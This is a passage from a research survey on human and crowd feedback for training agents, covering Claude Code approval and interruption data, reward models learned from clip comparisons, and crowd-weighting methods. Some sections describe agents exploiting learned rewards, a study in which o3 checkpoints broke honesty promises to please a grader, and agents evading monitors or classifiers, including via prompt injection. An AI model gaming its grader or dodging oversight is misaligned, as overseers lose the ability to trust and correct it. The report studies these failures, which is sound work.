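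Deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else at once produced the wrong robot, mainly because this ignored the order in which the robot had learned from the remaining users. Retraining on the remaining sessions in their original order came as close to the right robot as two training runs with different random seeds come to each other. An operator can do this only if the system has recorded who made each correction and the order of the updates.

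Even deleting one person's corrections failed to remove that person's influence when users only nudged the robot. If a user moves the robot's action 30% of the way toward what they want, 70% of the recorded correction is still the robot's own action, including habits it learned from other people. Everyone else's corrections therefore still contain traces of the person whose data was deleted. Crowd systems that average people's inputs with the agent's own action could have the same problem.

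Ignoring a harmful user's later input also left some of that user's influence in place. One such user had taught the robot to prefer a particular gap. After eight more rounds in which every remaining user opposed this habit, 15% of it remained because the software kept reusing the old corrections in training. Deleting those corrections from the stored data reduced this to 2%.

The log was less useful for finding out who had taught the robot something. Pathak and Krishna could use it to identify one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users of random tastes, however, removing each user in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections. The effects in this study were small compared with the randomness of training, and real people are less consistent than scripts. Voting would add a difficulty that the study did not test, because removing one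 worker can change the result of an earlier vote, and no log can record what the others would have done next if the vote had gone the other way.

### Approving and interrupting software agents

The largest body of data on people stopping agents comes from programmers using Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's language model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how they used the program's controls for approving and interrupting actions. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt when something went wrong.

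New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, and the data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

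In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which resembles the takeovers of stalled robots. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

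Having people approve every step turned out to be weak protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, though this alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. In a test reported by Hyrax, a software blog, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

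Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Such an attacker can search for gaps in the classifier, whereas the Road Runner agent found the gap in its blocker by chance.

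A group of tired reviewers would not easily match the classifier. If five people each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and any one of them can block a command, together they catch 52%. Reaching 89% would take about fifteen people, and even they would catch almost nothing if blocking required a majority vote. Replacing reviewers before they tire would help a little, since five people who each catch 17% would together catch 61%. Asking reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions may help more. According to Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, although people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

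### Operators, users and anonymous crowds

None of these studies had several people vote on whether to stop the same agent, so applying the results to a crowd involves some guesswork. The programmers knew what they wanted from the agent, and many of their interruptions gave it information a stranger wouldn't have had. They would also suffer the consequences of a mistake, while a paid worker loses at most a bonus. But unlike a worker paid only to watch, a user in a hurry has a reason to approve a risky command.

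Trained operators know the equipment and have practised taking over, yet their corrections were often poor. Crowd workers steering a robot arm with a keyboard and delayed video would probably do worse. Pausing the arm requires much less skill, and in the humanoid study one person paused the robot and another corrected it. A crowd could similarly pause the robot and leave the correction to a trained operator, but only if the machine can safely wait while the operator gets ready.

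A crowd also needs a different stopping rule from a single trusted operator, who can have a stop button that works at once. If any anonymous worker can stop the agent, one careless or hostile person can keep it from working, much as a group of Pokémon players stalled their game by repeatedly opening the menu. In the earlier example of five workers, requiring two workers to press the button instead of one removed most false alarms and missed hardly any mistakes, though the example assumed that the workers were alert and judged independently. Waiting for a second press also takes time, so the agent would have to slow down or announce its next action early enough for two people to object.

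## How live signals compare with a learned reward model

Waiting for a second press is a problem only when a crowd has to keep up with the agent. If people judge recordings instead, the agent can learn from a reward model trained on their judgments. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became famous through language models, but it took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots.

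### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusted its policy to maximise the reward that the model predicted.
2. The software cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and asked a person which was better. The person could also call them equal, or say that they weren't comparable, in which case the software dropped the pair.
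3. The software refitted the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

The reward model is a neural network that gives every step a score. Let R be the total score of a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person will prefer clip B to clip A:

P(B preferred) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if B leads by 1, and 88% if B leads by 2. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, the same unit as the voting weights Yamagata and colleagues gave their trainers.

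Suppose clip A shows Pac-Man turning left toward the ghost and clip B shows it going up. The model is still poor and gives A a total reward of 1.0 and B a total of 0.5, perhaps because there are more pellets on the left. It therefore predicts a 38% chance that a worker will choose B. The worker chooses B, so the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted this answer, is −ln 0.38, or 0.97.

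Fitting reduces the loss by raising B's total and lowering A's, each in proportion to the error of 0.62 (1 − 0.38). If one step moves each total by 0.62, A's falls to 0.38 and B's rises to 1.12. The model then gives B a 68% chance, and the loss for the same answer is 0.39.

When workers disagree about two options, the reward model learns a smaller difference between the options' scores. If 80% of workers choose B, the best fit scores B higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference would be the same whether every worker mildly preferred B or a fifth of them preferred the other option.

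People also occasionally press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. When someone slips on a pair whose totals differ by 5, this assumption reduces the loss from 5.0 to 2.9, so the mistake distorts the model less.

The agent makes fourteen decisions a second, so each clip of Pac-Man contains 14 to 28 moves. One answer changes the scores of all of them, regardless of which move made the difference. Over many comparisons, the losing clips have the ghost in common. Because the network uses screen images, it can apply what it has learned to corners of the maze that no worker has seen.

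### What the human effort buys

| | Live flag or suggestion | Comparison through a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What one answer covers | One move, or the last few | Two clips, with up to 28 moves each in Pac-Man |
| When people work | While the agent acts | Any time afterwards |
| Effect of a slow answer | The software may credit it to the wrong move | None, since the clips don't change |
| What remains when people leave | Usually a changed policy and the stored inputs | A model that can go on scoring new behaviour |
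| Can it stop a mistake? | Only if it arrives in time and the system acts on it | No |

In the study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons at four seconds each took about 47 minutes. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On some tasks, these agents did better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress.

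These figures show that human time need not grow in proportion to the agent's training time, which for Atari games can run to thousands of hours of play. They don't prove that a comparison is worth more than a flag, because the live experiments used different tasks and learning algorithms.

The two clips in a comparison usually start from different positions, so a worker may prefer the one in which Pac-Man was safe to begin with, even if the agent played better in the other. Flags on single moves largely avoid this problem, which gets worse for comparisons as tasks become longer and more varied. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found five-minute recordings of an agent doing household tasks too different from one another to compare.

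Later projects can reuse stored comparisons, even for agents that didn't exist when people made them. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) published crowd judgements for reuse, covering 30 tasks and more than 15 million steps. But a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people judged. Abramson and colleagues call such models "local" and expect to need new judgements as the agent changes. Live flags also become outdated, so Suhr and Artzi gave less weight to old ones.

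Comparisons come too late to protect anything during training, so a robot that learned from them would still need somebody with a stop button.

### When the agent exploits the reward model

A wrong flag usually affects only the moves close to it, but an error in a reward model affects every situation that looks similar, and training pushes the agent toward whatever the model scores highly, including by mistake. For example, if workers' comparisons have taught the model that distance from ghosts is good but have taught it little about pellets, an agent trained on it may sit in a far corner, collecting predicted reward and never finishing the maze.

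Comparisons show only the differences between scores and don't fix a zero point, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to average zero. Below-average scores are then negative. If death ends a game of Pac-Man and the agent expects such scores from its present position, it can do better by dying at once. The designer has to prevent this separately, for instance by hiding the end of the game from the learning algorithm.

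Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. For example, once Pac-Man starts hiding in the corner, workers see clips of it hiding and prefer clips in which it eats pellets. The next version of the reward model then gives hiding a lower score, a correction that is missing when the model is trained only once.

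New comparisons help only if people can see that something is wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that ordinary behaviour may not reveal. A language model may learn to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions.

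To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then put each copy in a situation where it could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's side also tended to grow during training, while its preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the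 grader changed little.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, but less direct evidence about crowds. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the experiment didn't involve a reward model built from crowd comparisons. A language model can reason about its grader and apply its conclusions in new situations, whereas a small Pac-Man agent has no beliefs about who is scoring it and finds errors in the reward by trial and error.

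Live oversight doesn't remove this risk. Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a deployed model, and a crowd with flag buttons does the same job. An agent could learn to avoid the mistakes that workers notice and keep making the ones they miss. To detect this, designers would need checks that the agent can't predict, such as experts reviewing recordings of moves that the crowd didn't flag.

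### Training a reward model on marked moments

Flags and reward models can work together. Abramson and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate people in a simulated house, where one player gives instructions and the other carries them out. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments when the player following the instructions made progress or went wrong. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 recordings, about 14 per five-minute recording.

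The marks resemble flags, but the raters worked from recordings and could move back and forth before choosing the moment to mark. Most recordings had only one rater, and the average was 1.2, so this very large crowd covered many recordings with almost no redundancy.

The reward model compares moments within one recording. Suppose the instruction is to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. A rater marks progress at 20 seconds, when the agent picks up the roll, and a mistake at 50 seconds, when it drops it on the floor. The training rule is as follows:

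- If there are only positive marks between two moments, the later moment should score higher. Here, 40 seconds should beat 10.
- If there are only negative marks, the later moment should score lower, so 60 seconds should lose to 40.
- If there are no marks, the two scores should be close, as at 25 and 40 seconds.
- If there are marks of both kinds, the software ignores the pair, as with 10 and 60 seconds.

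The agent's reward at each step is the change in this score, so the rewards over a whole recording add up to the final score minus the first. An agent that keeps dropping the roll and picking it up again therefore gains nothing overall, provided the model gives the same score each time the roll is back in the agent's hand. This guards against agents earning praise by repairing their own mistakes.

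The rule might also suit live flags, because it doesn't depend on exact timing. A press that came one second late would mislabel only the pairs with one moment inside that second. Abramson and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers also tested another way of using the same marks. They trained a second model to predict the marks themselves, and gave the agent a reward of +1 or −1 whenever this model predicted one. The resulting agent was better than the one that only imitated people, but significantly worse than the agent trained on comparisons between moments. The test directly compares two ways of using the same human input, though the researchers describe their work on the second model as preliminary.

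In live sessions with people, the agent trained on comparisons and imitation succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human rate in the same role. After a second round of recordings, marks and training on tower building, the agent did better than people at that task. Raters tend to judge what they can see at the moment. If they mark it as a mistake when the agent moves something that is in the way, the agent may learn to avoid a necessary step.

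Ji and Chen started from live ratings. Each person supervised an agent for 5 or 10 minutes, with their ratings guiding it directly, and a reward model then took over for 15 or 50 minutes. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, compares every pair of the ten ratings in each five-second window, which gives 45 comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and differences of less than 0.1 count as no preference. Comparing ratings only within a window removes the effect of slow changes in a person's standards, but not of reaction time. Since the ratings are half a second apart, a delay like Legion's would shift them by one or two places.

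Each of the 50 people watched a different agent. Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, then used all 50 models to compare pairs of clips from everyone's sessions. If 35 models scored the first clip higher, the pair received a label of 0.7, and a final reward model was trained on these labels. This made it possible to get 50 estimates for a clip that only one person had seen.

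They compared this with several alternatives, using the same ratings:

- Turning one person's ratings into comparisons worked better than predicting the ratings directly when the ratings came from the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one of the three games.
- Voting by the 50 models gave the best results with both groups. It also beat rewards designed by experts in the two games that had them.
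- Replacing the 0.7 with a plain majority label of 1 did worse in all three games.
- Putting everyone's data into a single training set did worse in two games but better in Bowling.

Voting has an advantage over one person's model partly because it uses more labour. Fifty people giving ten minutes each contribute more than eight hours, while an agent with its own trainer gets ten minutes. It is fairer to compare voting with a model trained on all the ratings combined into a single set, and the results of that comparison were mixed.

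### Comparisons that only suggest where to explore

A crowd's errors do less harm if they can't change the agent's goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) uses human comparisons only to decide where an agent should explore. In its method, HuGE, a person says which of two situations is closer to the goal. The software fits a Bradley–Terry model to these answers and uses it to pick a promising situation that the agent has already reached. It then sends the agent back there to try random actions.

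The agent then learns from wherever it ended up. If it was trying to reach the stove and arrived at the fridge, the recording is still a correct example of how to reach the fridge. With enough such examples, it learns routes to many places, eventually including the goal. A misleading comparison wastes time by sending the agent exploring in the wrong direction, but the examples it records there are still correct.

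In the crowd experiment, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 comparisons for a simulated robot in a kitchen. They worked whenever they liked, and 30 comparisons took less than two minutes on average, so all of them took about three hours. The crowd's agent learned better than one trained with comparisons from a program. It also did better than an agent guided by four people, but those four gave only 1,670 comparisons, so the result can't show that a more varied crowd is better.

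Torne and colleagues also compared HuGE with training on a learned reward in six simulated tasks, and HuGE did better. A program supplied the feedback in that test, so the results don't show how the two methods would respond to human errors. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the feedback, HuGE took longer but still learned the task.

A real robot learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 comparisons over 20 hours of training. Because the method needs so few comparisons and nobody has to be present at a particular moment, a crowd would be able to supervise many robots. But the method requires a goal that the agent can reach, such as an object in the right place. Clearing the maze could be such a goal for Pac-Man, but avoiding needless risks with ghosts concerns how it plays along the way. Random exploration also makes accidents more likely, so a robot would need separate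 protection.

### Cleaning and combining a crowd's comparisons

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, and controlled the quality of their labels before training the reward model. Workers read a description of the task and the standards for judging it, then studied five examples that experts had answered and explained. The researchers also mixed in questions that experts had already answered and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

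On one driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the remaining labels agreed with the experts 98% of the time. That figure overstates the labels' accuracy, because the filter selects labels by their agreement with experts. The filter also requires experts who know the right answer, so it suits driving rules better than matters of taste.

The table shows how often simulated cars succeeded after training on three kinds of reward. The hand-made reward combined eight factors, and a program used it to answer the same kind of comparisons that the crowd answered.

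| Driving task | Hand-made reward | Program's comparisons | Crowd's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turning left across traffic | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The crowd's comparisons worked about as well as the hand-made reward on average, and much better for left turns. In each of five Atari games, agents scored higher with the crowd's labels than with the program's, although in Breakout they scored less than half of what they did with the game's own reward. All these agents learned from existing recordings and couldn't try out new behaviour during training, so they had less opportunity to exploit the reward model than an agent that keeps playing.

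*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weighted workers without any expert answers, using the spectral meta-learner, a method based on how often workers agree. If each answer is +1 or −1 and workers err independently, the covariance between two workers' answers is proportional to e₁e₂, where e is 2C − 1, as in the earlier calculation with three workers. The method puts the covariances for all pairs in a matrix and uses the entries of its leading eigenvector as voting weights, since they are roughly proportional to each worker's e.

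A worker who is right 90% of the time thus has four times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time (0.8 against 0.2). Five workers at 60% could outvote the worker at 90%, but with log-odds weights it would take six. Both methods give a negative weight to a worker who is usually wrong.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 workers, most of whom erred on 15% to 40% of comparisons. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when workers differed more in accuracy. When the advantage was about 4 points, the weighted vote also produced better agents on three simulated robots, but the agents benefited little when the two votes were about equally accurate.

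The weights can also reveal a disagreement about goals. In one simulation, 11 workers wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. Later, when the robot did both well, the groups agreed about the clips and the weights no longer separated them. A negative weight early on could mean that a worker is careless or hostile, or that they want something else.

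This method requires every worker to answer every question. With 15 workers, 700 comparisons at four seconds each would take 11.7 hours of labour, instead of 47 minutes with one worker. Having every worker answer the same questions is much easier to arrange for recordings than for a live crowd like Legion's. The simulations didn't include real people, whose errors may not be independent.

### Direct tests of different signals

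None of these studies sets live flags against clip comparisons on the same task with the same amount of human time. Some do compare other types of feedback directly. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving. They trained reward models on each:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
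- demonstrations by an expert
- corrections, in which an expert does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups.

With error-free feedback, descriptions and comparisons between groups generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback trained agents as good as the expert, but in others, agents trained on any type of feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

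Metz and colleagues used about 10,000 examples of each type, but the types require different amounts of human work. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take 11 hours. Correcting 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps would require an expert to take control 10,000 times. The descriptions contained average rewards that the software calculated from the true reward, and a person could hardly estimate these as precisely. The ranking therefore shows how much a reward model can learn from each type under ideal conditions, not which type a crowd should use.

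*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of learning from live takeovers on a real robot arm. Its method treats each takeover as a comparison between the action the robot proposed and the one the person chose. Without using a reward model, it moves the policy toward the person's action and away from the robot's. The strength of this effect depends on the situation, and it fades when the robot's current action looks as good as the person's. The robot also receives a reward of 1 for completing the task, and learns from that too.

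The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help after training.

| Use of the takeovers | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the person's actions only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Adding them to the robot's stored experience | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Combining task reward with partial copying | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Learning values from takeovers, without task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
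| Feeding comparisons into the value estimates | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| Comparing actions directly, as in OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Several methods did equally well on the bell task, and partial copying nearly matched OHP-RL on the sandbag task. When people only moved the robot away from danger instead of toward the goal, partial copying's success rate on the sandbag task fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. A crowd's corrections would often be this rough, so treating them as comparisons seems safer than copying them. But takeovers alone were not enough. Without learning from the task reward, OHP-RL succeeded only 34% of the time even on the bell task.

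A single reward model can also learn from several kinds of signal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each human input as a choice among options, where people are more likely to choose better options. A clip comparison is a choice between two clips. At the junction, pressing "up" is a choice among four exits, and its probability would be exp(R_up) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all four exits. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue.

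A person's choice of signal can also be informative. In an example with a robot near lava, the person could either correct its path or switch it off. A program that took this choice into account ruled out more possible reward functions than one that considered only the correction or the shutdown itself. The advantage disappeared when people chose between the two at random. In Pac-Man, a worker who presses only the "wrong" button when arrow keys are also available may be indicating that no better exit was obvious.
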